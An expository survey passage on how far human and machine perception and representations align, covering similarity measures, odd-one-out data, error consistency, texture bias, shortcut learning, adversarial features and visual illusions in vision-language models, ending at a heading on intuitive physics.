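The machine's nearest neighbour for the cat is the cushion, despite the score of 0.71. The score is high mainly because both tables put the lamp far from the animals. If the researchers had used a bookshelf instead of the cushion, the tables might have agreed perfectly, even though the machine would still have had a concept of "furry thing" where the owner has "cat". A high score therefore does not show that two systems share concepts outside the tested items. The choice of items can change the score a good deal in practice. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, a 2026 paper, introduces a measure of how far vision networks agree on a single picture, and uses it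 to select pictures that raise or lower the measured alignment between vision and language models.

A low score can mislead too, since two observers may use the same dimensions but give them different weights. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (*Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, 2025) had AI models rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. They turned each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map and compared it with a map based on human ratings. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.93 for lightness but only 0.32 for red–green hue. When they gave GPT-4o's map ten dimensions, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80. The ratings contained the information about hue, but it was spread over dimensions that the smaller map left out.

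### The odd one out

Collecting a rating for every pair is slow, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. Cognitive scientists often use the odd-one-out task instead. Participants see three pictures and pick the one that does not fit, which shows which two they find most alike. The task requires no words or rating scale. The largest collection, THINGS, contains about 4.7 million such choices by some 12,000 people, covering 1,854 kinds of object.

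Researchers find the two pictures that a network represents most similarly and take the third as its choice of odd one out. Given the cat, the dog and the cushion, the owner would pick the cushion and the machine would pick the dog. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives a real example with a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision networks pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as texture and background colour.

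People's judgements also depend on what else is in view. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart could go with the canoe as a vehicle or, because of the horse, with the dog as an animal. When a picture of a deer accompanied the three, people picked the canoe as the odd one out. A network that assigns each picture one fixed vector cannot adjust its choice to the context. Born and colleagues added a component that reweights the similarities according to the context picture, which improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15%. A single table of dissimilarities therefore simplifies the person's judgements as well as the machine's.

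### Agreement on mistakes

Two systems can organise objects alike and still fail on different ones. They can also be equally accurate for entirely different reasons. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed checking whether two observers make their mistakes on the same items, which they call error consistency. It uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

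Two observers agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are independent, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose the owner and the machine each label 100 dim pictures and each get 60 right. By chance alone, they would be expected to agree on a fraction 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 of the pictures. If both are right on 48 pictures and both are wrong on 28, they agree on 76. Then κ = (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative κ means each tends to succeed where the other fails.

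κ does not depend on which mistakes the observers make. If the owner takes the cat for a dog and the machine takes it for a cushion, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. The maximum κ also depends on how accurate the observers are. In one of the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, people recognised 75% of silhouettes and networks 54% on average. Observers with these accuracies can agree on at most 79% of the pictures, so κ cannot exceed about 0.56, even if the network recognises only silhouettes that the person also recognises. If both observers are always right, κ is undefined, so researchers use difficult material such as silhouettes, blurred photographs or illusions.

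Geirhos and colleagues found that the standard vision networks of the time agreed with one another even more than people did. The κ between networks and people was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Those networks are now very old, but the test's logic still applies. A κ near zero is evidence against a shared strategy if people agree well with one another on the same pictures. A high κ is weaker evidence for a shared strategy, because different methods can produce the same results, as quicksort and mergesort do when they sort a list by different steps.

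### Training networks on human judgements

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025) describes AligNet, a method for bringing a network's similarities closer to people's. The difficulty was that THINGS has millions of judgements but only a few thousand pictures, so a large network trained directly on it soon fits those pictures too closely and forgets other skills.

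They therefore first made a teacher model by freezing a strong vision network and fitting only a linear adjustment of its output to the human choices. On held-out choices, the teacher's choices matched people's 61.7% of the time. The most any model could reach is about 66.7%, because people's choices vary. The researchers then used the teacher's representations to sort the pictures in ImageNet, a much larger collection, into clusters, and drew sets of three pictures from these. For each set, they used the teacher to compute the probability that each picture was the odd one out. Finally, they trained other vision networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities.

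To test the students, the researchers collected new human judgements at three levels of abstraction. The table gives the range of scores across networks; guessing would score 33%.

| Pictures to compare | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| From the same category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Across a category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

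The largest gains were for broadly different categories, where the worst network had been close to guessing. One network had represented lizards as similar to plants and fruit with the same colours, textures or backgrounds, but after training it represented them as similar to other animals. The students' scores can exceed the rate at which people agree with one another, because the right answer is the majority's choice and individuals often choose differently. For pictures from the same category, the best score did not change. The students' uncertainty also came to match people's more closely. On the broadest comparisons, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

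The students also generalised better. Given a single labelled picture per category, they improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. All of them improved when tested on subtypes that differed from those in training. They also all improved on a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, by up to 9.5 percentage points. However, *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* cites an experiment in which both highly aligned and highly misaligned networks learned better from a few examples than those in between, so making a network's similarities more human-like does not always help.

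Mehta and Bonner's results suggest that much of the agreement measured this way concerns broad categories. They divided ImageNet pictures into eight classes by splitting them at the median along each of the three main dimensions of another network's representations. Networks trained from scratch to tell as few as eight such classes apart matched the human similarity judgements in THINGS better than every other network tested, including much larger ones. Most pairs among 1,854 kinds of object come from different broad categories, so a network can score well on them without distinguishing breeds of cat.

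### Do large networks converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, even without such training, networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as pictures or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them, and that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one. They acknowledge that convergence has limits, because different sensors may capture different information. For example, touch can convey shape but not colour.

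Their main measure compares nearest neighbours. For each item i, let Nₖ(i) be its k nearest neighbours in one network and N′ₖ(i) its k nearest neighbours in the other. The score is the average of

|Nₖ(i) ∩ N′ₖ(i)| / k.

In the living room, with k = 1, the dog's nearest neighbour is the cat and the lamp's is the cushion in both the owner's and the machine's tables. The nearest neighbours of the cat and the cushion differ between the tables, so two of the four objects match and the score is 1/2, compared with 1/3 by chance.

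Among 78 vision networks, those that solved more tasks were more alike. Huh and colleagues also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the captions to language models. Better language models agreed more with the vision networks on which items were neighbours. As further evidence of shared structure, Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment that matched a vision model's categories to a language model's without any paired examples. The method classified 51.1% of pictures correctly in a ten-category set, where guessing would give 10%.

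But larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. When a network has many units relative to the number of test items, some measures give a positive score even to unrelated representations. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks offer more chances of a lucky one. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their captions, repeated the whole comparison many times, and took as a threshold τ the score that unrelated pairings exceed only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

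max((s − τ)/(s_max − τ), 0),

where s is the original score and s_max the highest possible one. With a maximum of 1 and a threshold of 0.30, for example, a score of 0.40 shrinks to 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when they measured alignment with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole similarity tables and depends mostly on their broadest patterns. It stayed near 0.85 when they compared nearest neighbours instead. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) tries to reconcile the two views by treating likeness as a set of criteria. Its theory implies that the training procedure and the objective determine which of these criteria networks reliably meet when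 they are trained independently.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even the agreement on neighbours is mostly coarse. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and they may count as nearest only because the set contains nothing closer. In a larger set, a vision network might find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the set to 15 million, agreement between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the size of the set alone does not explain the drop. Longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words. Recent language models no longer followed the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although they partly did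 on tests closer to predicting the next word.

The evidence therefore best supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Even a shared representation may not be learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks were more alike on CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), apparently because their architectures were similar. The trained models agreed most in the layers that process the input, but this agreement did not extend to the later steps that turn the input into an answer. So a high score does not show that two systems use their representations in the same way.

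Ramidi and Scharp raise a different objection to the hypothesis. They accept the shared structure but doubt that it reveals a fundamental level of reality, because all the data come from human activity on Earth. This objection may not matter to the cat's owner. If the machine learned from pictures and captions made by people, its broad categories may resemble the owner's whatever the deeper reason, which would make the correspondence c easier to find. There is less reason to expect this resemblance if the data have no human counterpart, as with infrared sensor readings.

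### Predicting in both directions

Vision networks have also seemed to converge with brains, because their activity predicts how brain cells respond to the same pictures. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar tested the reverse, how well brain cells' responses predict the activity of network units. They used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the pictures included 1,320 natural or realistic images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, and 300 drawings, outlines and other stylised versions.

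The best networks explained about half of the variance in the brain cells' responses, but those responses could not predict many of the networks' units. Prediction between two monkeys worked equally well in both directions. Recordings cover only a small sample of cells, and a larger sample might predict more of the units, but the comparison between monkeys suggests that sample size is not the whole explanation. The units that the brain cells predicted were more relevant to behaviour.

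RSA cannot detect this asymmetry, because it gives the same score whichever system comes first. A network can contain everything needed to predict the brain's responses and much else, just as c can map the machine's states to the owner's while discarding detail. A researcher who tested only the usual direction, predicting the brain from the network, would not notice the network's extra information.

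Training can reduce the asymmetry. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, added a term to a vision network's training objective that concentrated the variation in its activity in fewer dimensions. The share of the units' variance that macaque brain cells could explain rose from 12% to 29%, but the network became somewhat worse at predicting the brain cells. At least part of the unexplained variance therefore depends on how the network is trained, but reducing it also removed some of what the network shared with the brain.

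## Differences in what people and machines perceive

A similarity score measures how much two systems differ but not why. A person and a machine can perceive the same scene differently because they have different sensors, use different features of the same input, or started with different expectations. The remedy depends on the cause. If a machine doesn't use a cat's outline, for example, a better camera won't help. Retraining the machine also won't help a person who can't see the infrared light that its camera detects.

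### Different sensors

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) collects estimates of how much information the human senses deliver. Vision provides about 10 million bits per second, touch 1 million, hearing and smell 100,000 each, and taste 1,000. The figures date from the 1980s and are accurate only to within about a factor of ten. A cat owner who checks a home camera from work receives a small part of this information and misses a miaow from behind the sofa. An infrared sensor would give the machine information that no human sense provides.

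Words are a poor way to make up for differences in perception. Speech carries about 39 bits per second in many languages, so conveying everything in one second of vision would take about three days. Most of that detail would be of no interest, so a short description such as "the cat is behind the sofa" is enough when the speaker knows what matters. When nobody knows yet which details matter, sharing the picture is better than describing it.

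People and vision networks can receive different input from the same camera, because the networks often work on a shrunken copy of the picture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, used pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, about a fortieth of the pixels in a full HD video frame. The tip of an ear above the sofa could be visible in the owner's video but lost in such a copy. Researchers have to remove this difference to compare features fairly, and Burgert and colleagues did so by giving people and networks the same small pictures.

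### Texture and shortcuts

The best-known difference in features is texture bias. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four convolutional networks, the standard vision networks of the time, sorted them into 16 categories. The researchers counted only the answers that matched one of the two objects and computed

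shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture; increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness" (Geirhos et al., 2019) compared people with four neural networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People took a cat with elephant skin for a cat, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, took it for an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

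The training task explains much of this. A network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary test pictures, so training did not require a network to find the whole outline. When the researchers replaced the texture of every training picture with the style of a random painting, small patches were no longer enough, and a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

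*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) treats texture bias as one case of a wider problem, in which a network learns a rule that works on the training data and on test data from the same source but fails when conditions change. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the category. It could not have inferred from the training data that shape was the intended rule.

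A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays did surprisingly badly at new hospitals because it had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and how common pneumonia was there. Animals take shortcuts too. Rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze were actually smelling the paint. In the living room, if the owner puts a blanket on the rug only when the cat is at home, a machine might learn to report a cat whenever the blanket is there. Its reports could be right for months, until the owner left the blanket out while the cat was away.

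### Patterns that people do not use

Some features that networks use are practically invisible to people. An adversarial example is a picture that a network labels wrongly because of a change too small for a person to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the change often adds a pattern that people do not use, but that does predict the network's chosen label in ordinary pictures. Researchers had previously tended to regard such errors as aberrations.

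They define a feature as a function f that turns a picture x into a number. Let the label y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a cushion. The feature is useful if, for some ρ > 0,

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over pictures. It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst small change δ that an adversary could make to each picture, so that for some γ > 0,

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

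Suppose the animal's outline and a faint pattern in its fur are two features, each with the value +1 or −1, and each matches the label in 90 of 100 pictures. Both averages are then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If small changes can flip the outline in only 5 of the 90 matching pictures, its worst-case average is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, and it is robust. If small changes can flip the faint pattern in every picture, its worst-case average is −1. Nothing in ordinary training favors the outline, because both features improve accuracy equally.

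In the main experiment, the researchers tested whether a network could learn from such patterns alone. They used the training pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They changed each picture slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong; a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". When the new classes were random, a network trained on these pictures still classified 63.3% of normal test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. In a stricter version, the researchers always replaced a class with the same other class, so a network that had learned from the visible objects would have been systematically wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7%. This version is better evidence because a network trained with random labels can still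 learn a little from the visible information.

The account does not cover every adversarial example, since another researcher has constructed some that exploit no useful pattern. People can also sometimes detect the patterns, at least partly. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people did much better than chance at guessing the labels a computer would give to most of the adversarial pictures. Using the patterns is fine if only accuracy on ordinary pictures matters, but it is a mistake when somebody can tamper with the pictures or when the owner wants to check why the machine labelled a picture as a cat.

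### Where current models stand

These networks are very old, and later work has also weakened the claim about texture. Burgert and colleagues point out that the conflicting texture filled the background of the original test pictures, which favoured texture answers from networks. The human participants chose their answers from icons that resembled silhouettes, which may have favoured shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the first point by showing that removing the background texture, while keeping the object's shape intact, raised networks' shape bias about as much as training on stylised pictures had.

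Burgert and colleagues removed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small contours as well as the overall outline. People kept 76% after the shuffling. The old networks apparently depended more on local shape than on texture. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept 62%, and models trained on both pictures and text came closest to people overall.

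*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision networks still went mainly by texture when it conflicted with shape, while networks trained with the help of language shifted towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes generative models, which learn what whole pictures look like, as leaning much more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that the wording of the prompt can also shift the preference in vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. Developers can therefore change texture bias through training, much as AligNet changed networks' similarity judgements.

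Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite pictures relied more on texture and networks for medical pictures more on colour. A forest seen from above has little outline, so a strong preference for shape could be a handicap in satellite pictures.

### Different expectations

Two observers can also use the same features and reach different conclusions because they started with different expectations. Suppose the owner and the machine see a dim shape on the armchair, and both judge that a cat is three times as likely as a cushion to look like that. If the owner thought a cat and a cushion equally likely beforehand, the owner's probability of a cat is now 75%. If the machine learned from pictures in which nine out of ten such shapes were cats, its odds of a cat are 9 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96%.

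Text strongly shapes what current models expect. Xie and Alanwar gave models conflicting cues, for example in a picture and its accompanying text, and varied how reliable each cue was. An ideal observer gives more weight to the more reliable cue. The models adjusted the weight they gave each cue in the right direction, but only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would, and many answers copied the text. *C³PO* (2026), a benchmark that includes conflicts between pictures, sound and text, found a large gap between people and leading models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

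Familiar pictures also create expectations. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered classic visual illusions so that, for example, two circles that are equal in the famous figure really differed in size. They counted an answer as correct only if the model correctly answered both a question ("same?") and its opposite ("different?"). GPT-5 was right on 91.7% of the original figures but only 4.5% of the altered ones. When the researchers removed the misleading surroundings from the altered figures, it was right on 52.2%. GPT-5 could thus often detect the change, but when shown the full figure it usually followed its expectation instead.

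Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, saw an extreme case in Gemini Flash models that could draw lines on the pictures. The models correctly drew a straight line next to a visibly curved one, then often reported that the curved line was straight. Wang and Wang suspect this happens because almost every illusion picture on the internet shows a real illusion, so a model rarely encounters a picture in training that only resembles one.

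### Describing blur and showing blur

If text can override a picture, perhaps it can also make a machine see as a particular person does. Designers already give models personas such as "You have low vision" and use them in place of people in user studies. Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, tested whether this works by separating several kinds of answer:

- In its own answer, the model receives the original picture and a neutral prompt.
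- In a persona answer, it receives the original picture and a description of the viewer.
- In a changed-image answer, it receives an altered picture, such as a blurred one, and no persona.
- In an estimate, it states how a group of people would answer, without answering for itself.

Chen divided the change in a model's score by the change in people's scores, so 1 means the model was affected as much as people were and 0 means it was not affected.

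For the blur test, four people with normal sight had named objects in greyscale photos at eight levels of blur, seeing each photo for a fifth of a second. Chen gave 14 models either the blurred photos or sharp ones with a persona that stated the matching eyesight. Stating the eyesight did not change how well any model recognized objects. At the strongest level, 20/940 vision, people could only guess, but the models with the persona still named 84% to 98% of the objects. Blurring the photos lowered every model's accuracy. In seven models, including the study's three frontier models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol), accuracy fell as much as it did in people.

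The frontier models estimated people's loss from blur at 80% to 98% of its true value, so they did not lack knowledge about blur. Chen also trained probes on the internal activity of three open models to read how blurred a photo was. The probes' reading rose one-to-one with real blur, but at most 17% as much with blur described in text. The object in the photo was as easy to read from the activity with the description as without it.

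Personas based on real people did little better. Chen described 56 readers with low vision to the models, giving each person's acuity on a letter chart, contrast sensitivity and diagnosis. The frontier models stopped reading at about the stated acuity, and their predictions of the smallest print each person could read were no more accurate than the stated acuity itself. The descriptions contained more information than the models used. A simple regression on the same three facts partly predicted who would read worse than their acuity suggested, with a correlation of 0.38, while no model's correlation exceeded 0.20.

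In a test where viewers arrange coloured caps by hue, the best colour-blind persona produced the right type of error in 44 of 60 arrangements, while a textbook rule did so in all 60. Changing the colours in the picture instead of using a persona produced it in 54 to 59. Personas also failed to reproduce differences between groups. In one study, all 19 deaf or hard-of-hearing viewers and 14 of 27 English viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, but every persona in both groups preferred two lines. Chen used short personas, so richer descriptions might do better, and several of the human groups were small.

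Chen's last test used ten types of illusion, and 256 people answered questions such as "Which red line is longer?" The illusion effect is the error rate when the surroundings are misleading minus the error rate when they are helpful. The table gives each model's effect as a share of the effect in people.

| Model | Own answers | Estimate of people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 76% |
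| GPT-6 Sol | 8% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 85% |

The estimates were good on average but unreliable for particular illusions. Gemini and Sol predicted almost no effect for the Poggendorff illusion, which strongly misleads people. In this illusion, a slanted line passes behind a bar and seems out of line with its continuation on the other side. Adding a young-adult persona to the text prompt raised Gemini's own illusion effect from 20% to 84% of people's, with errors mostly on the pictures that mislead people. Chen interprets this as recall, because the model can produce the human error once it has information about which way people err.

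### Asking how a figure looks

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Watanabe drew new versions of 25 classic illusions so that the models could not have seen the exact pictures before. Each came in three forms: the normal illusion, a version with the misleading elements reversed, and a control without them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because the fins on one point outwards and the fins on the other point inwards. Reversing the fins should make the other line look longer.

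Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking off and on, gave 460,800 one-word answers to questions with eight kinds of instruction. The instructions ranged from a false claim ("the bottom line is slightly longer") to the truth, and included a neutral question, a warning and the name of the illusion. One version asked which line was *actually* longer, and the others asked which *looked* longer. The models could also answer "same".

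Illusion answers became rare when the question was about the physical fact. Haiku without thinking gave them 13% of the time, and the other three settings 3% or less. They returned when the question was about appearance, and the models still gave them 71% to 89% of the time after being told that the lines were equal.

Asking which line looks longer "even so" invites a model to pick a side. Watanabe therefore also calculated, among the answers that named a side, the share D that named the illusion's side:

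D = illusion side / (illusion side + other side).

A model that always answers "top" gets a D of 0.5, because reversing the figure moves the illusion to the other line. After being told the truth, Sonnet with thinking had a D of 0.85, while Haiku without thinking was close to chance at 0.55. When Watanabe made the false claim instead, Sonnet's side answers mostly followed it on control pictures but mostly contradicted it on illusions.

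For five figures, models apparently answered by recognizing the illusion. They said that the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna–Brelstaff rings, two still pictures that seem to move, were moving even in the control versions, which look still to people. They also reported a spiral in the control for the Fraser spiral and a triangle in the control for the Kanizsa triangle. They gave these answers at least 90% of the time in every setting. For the fifth figure, the rotating snakes, Haiku named the same direction of rotation whichever way the figure was drawn, but Sonnet with thinking named the direction that the drawing predicts.

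### Whether the two studies conflict

Chen's frontier models rarely gave the illusion answer, while Watanabe's models gave it most of the time. Much of this difference comes from the wording of the question. Chen asked which line *is* longer. Watanabe's models also gave very few illusion answers to the closest equivalent, which line is *actually* longer.

The pictures also differed. In Chen's, the correct answer was one of the two targets, whereas in Watanabe's illusions the targets were equal, so the correct answer was "same". Watanabe's evidence on the physical question is therefore incomplete. A model could answer "same" because it recognises the figure and has learned that its lines are equal, as GPT-5 seemed to do in the study by Sun and colleagues. Watanabe did check that the models could detect a real difference of 10%, but only in controls without the misleading elements. Chen's test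 is stronger on this point because its pictures combined real differences with misleading surroundings, and the frontier models still did well.

The studies also had no models in common, and Watanabe tested models from only one developer and no people. Models can behave differently on the same test, and in Chen's study their results ranged from 1% to 20%. A direct comparison would require asking the same models and people both questions about the same pictures.

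The results are therefore compatible, but they do not show what the appearance answers mean. The misleading elements may distort something in the model's processing, as they do in human vision, or the model may be repeating how people describe such figures. The reversed drawings rule out a fixed preference for one side, but the model could still be finding the line with outward fins and recalling that this line usually looks longer. Chen's estimates and Gemini's young-adult persona make recall more plausible, because they show that models have this information and can use it for individual pictures. Watanabe accepts that the data cannot separate the two explanations.

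Asking about the physical fact may not always be enough. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) asked which of 11 dots in a column a short slanted line would hit if extended. The right answer was the top dot, but only 6 of 131 people gave it when counting from the top, and the average answer was between the fourth and fifth dots. Five vision-language models erred in the same direction. They had probably not memorised the illusion, because little has been written about it, and when the researchers asked four models to name it, including two of these five, none could.

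The researchers could examine only one model internally. A probe on its vision component identified the correct dot with an average error of about 0.6 dots, while the model's answers were off by four to six dots. Asking the model to ignore prior knowledge and go by the pixels did not help. The correct information had reached the model but was lost before it answered.

The resemblance to people is less certain, because the correct dot was at the end of the column, so any error had to be downwards. On the study's scale from 0 (correct) to 10, a model that always chose the middle dot would score 5. People averaged 4.15, and three of the five models scored 4.91, 4.95 and 5.17. These models may have shared a human bias, or they may have just chosen dots near the middle.

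The second explanation would fit the results of *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026). When asked for the slant of a dotted surface, vision-language models mostly gave a few stock answers, such as 0° or 45°, although probes found the geometry in the vision part of the models. People also misjudge such surfaces, typically perceiving little more than half the true slant, but their judgements change gradually with the slant.

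### Equal averages with different causes

In the study by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48.1% accuracy on illusions. GPT-5 mostly repeated the well-known answer, scoring 91.7% on original figures and 4.5% on altered ones. Haiku scored 45.5% and 50.7%, so its accuracy hardly depended on whether the figure was the original. An instruction to ignore prior knowledge would probably affect the two models very differently, since on size illusions it raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered figures by 64 percentage points and lowered it on originals by 84, while both changes for Haiku were about 5 points.

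A match between a machine and people can be just as misleading. In Chen's study, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an average Müller-Lyer effect 99% as large as people's. But only outward fins distorted the model's judgments of line length, while people are misled by inward fins too. When Chen asked the model for lengths in pixels, it added about half a pixel for each pixel of outward fin. Moving the fins slightly away from the line removed 82% of the effect. The model was apparently counting part of the fins as line. A developer who saw only the average might wrongly expect the model to share people's errors on other figures, including those with inward fins.

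Ratios such as shape bias can hide even more than averages do. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Training can therefore raise a network's shape bias just by making it worse at recognising textures.

It helps to compare the errors of people and models item by item. Chen did this for blurred photos and found an error agreement (κ) of at most 0.35 between a model and people, and 0.40 between two people. In that case, people and models with similar averages also agreed a fair amount about which photos were hard.

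### When a difference helps a joint task

Suppose the owner and the machine each answer "Is there a cat in this picture?" correctly 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the machine adds nothing. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right 99% of the time. But they disagree on 18% of the pictures, and settling those disagreements by coin toss would give 81% + 9% = 90%, no better than either alone. Making different mistakes is useful only if the owner can find out which answer is right, for example with a second camera or a call to a neighbour.

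Other tasks need both the person and the machine to be right. If the owner sees the cat on the windowsill and tells the machine to close the window once the cat has moved, the machine must also be able to tell where the cat is. If each is right 90% of the time, both are right 81% of the time when their mistakes are independent, compared with 90% when their mistakes coincide. Differences in perception therefore make it harder for each to act on what the other perceives, though they help when one checks the other.

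The first situation is common in medicine, where Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues note that the aim may be to improve on human performance rather than copy it. A network that finds a tumour from a pattern no radiologist uses is valuable if a biopsy can confirm the finding, but dangerous if the pattern is really a hospital's metal token visible in the scan and nobody can check. The 2019 workshop paper *People and AI See Things Different* recommends basing communication on what both sides perceive, while letting people inspect the system and step in when necessary.

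When a person and a machine perceive different things, the machine could still warn the person if it can predict what they see. Zhang and colleagues point out that much cooperation depends on such predictions. Chen's estimates suggest that frontier models can already predict what groups of people perceive. For blur, however, the estimates recovered only 42% to 74% of people's loss when the models had to make them photo by photo. A machine could therefore anticipate that a dim, blurry video will be hard for people in general, but it would be less reliable at predicting whether they will miss the cat in a particular frame.

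## Differences in what people and machines predict

Suppose the cat has pushed a box of biscuits to the edge of the living room table. The owner and the machine may agree about everything in the picture and still disagree about whether the box will fall. One way to predict this is by simulation. The observer estimates the present state, applies a rule for how states change over a short interval, and then applies the rule again to each result. A wrong prediction can come from a poor estimate or a poor rule, and small errors in either can grow at every step.

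### A few noisy runs

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, argued that people run a mental simulation when they see at a glance that a stack of dishes will topple. They compared the mind to a video game's physics engine, which computes how objects move and collide, except that the mental version is approximate and works with probabilities. A standard test is to ask people whether a tower of blocks will fall. On this account, because people can't see exactly where each block is, the mind simulates the tower several times from slightly different starting positions. The share of runs in which the tower falls becomes the person's estimate of the probability that it will fall.

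For the biscuit box, let m be the distance by which its centre of mass lies beyond the edge of the table, so that the box falls if m is positive. Suppose m is really −1 cm, and the owner's estimates of m have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation σ of 2 cm. Each run then ends in a fall with probability

Φ(m/σ) = Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.31,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The box will certainly stay where it is, but 31% is a reasonable judgement for someone who cannot see the exact position. At m = −4 cm the probability is 2%, and at +4 cm it is 98%, so a graph of the owner's judgements against m would be S-shaped.

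*Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* (Bass, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes versions of the theory in which people run only a few simulations at a time. With five runs at m = −1 cm, there is a 16% chance that the box falls in none of them, so the owner might feel sure on one occasion and doubtful on the next.

*A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* reports that noisy simulations match people's predictions on a variety of tasks. It notes that people could also be using rules, if the rules covered general physical behaviour and not just one kind of scene.

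### Errors that a full simulation would not make

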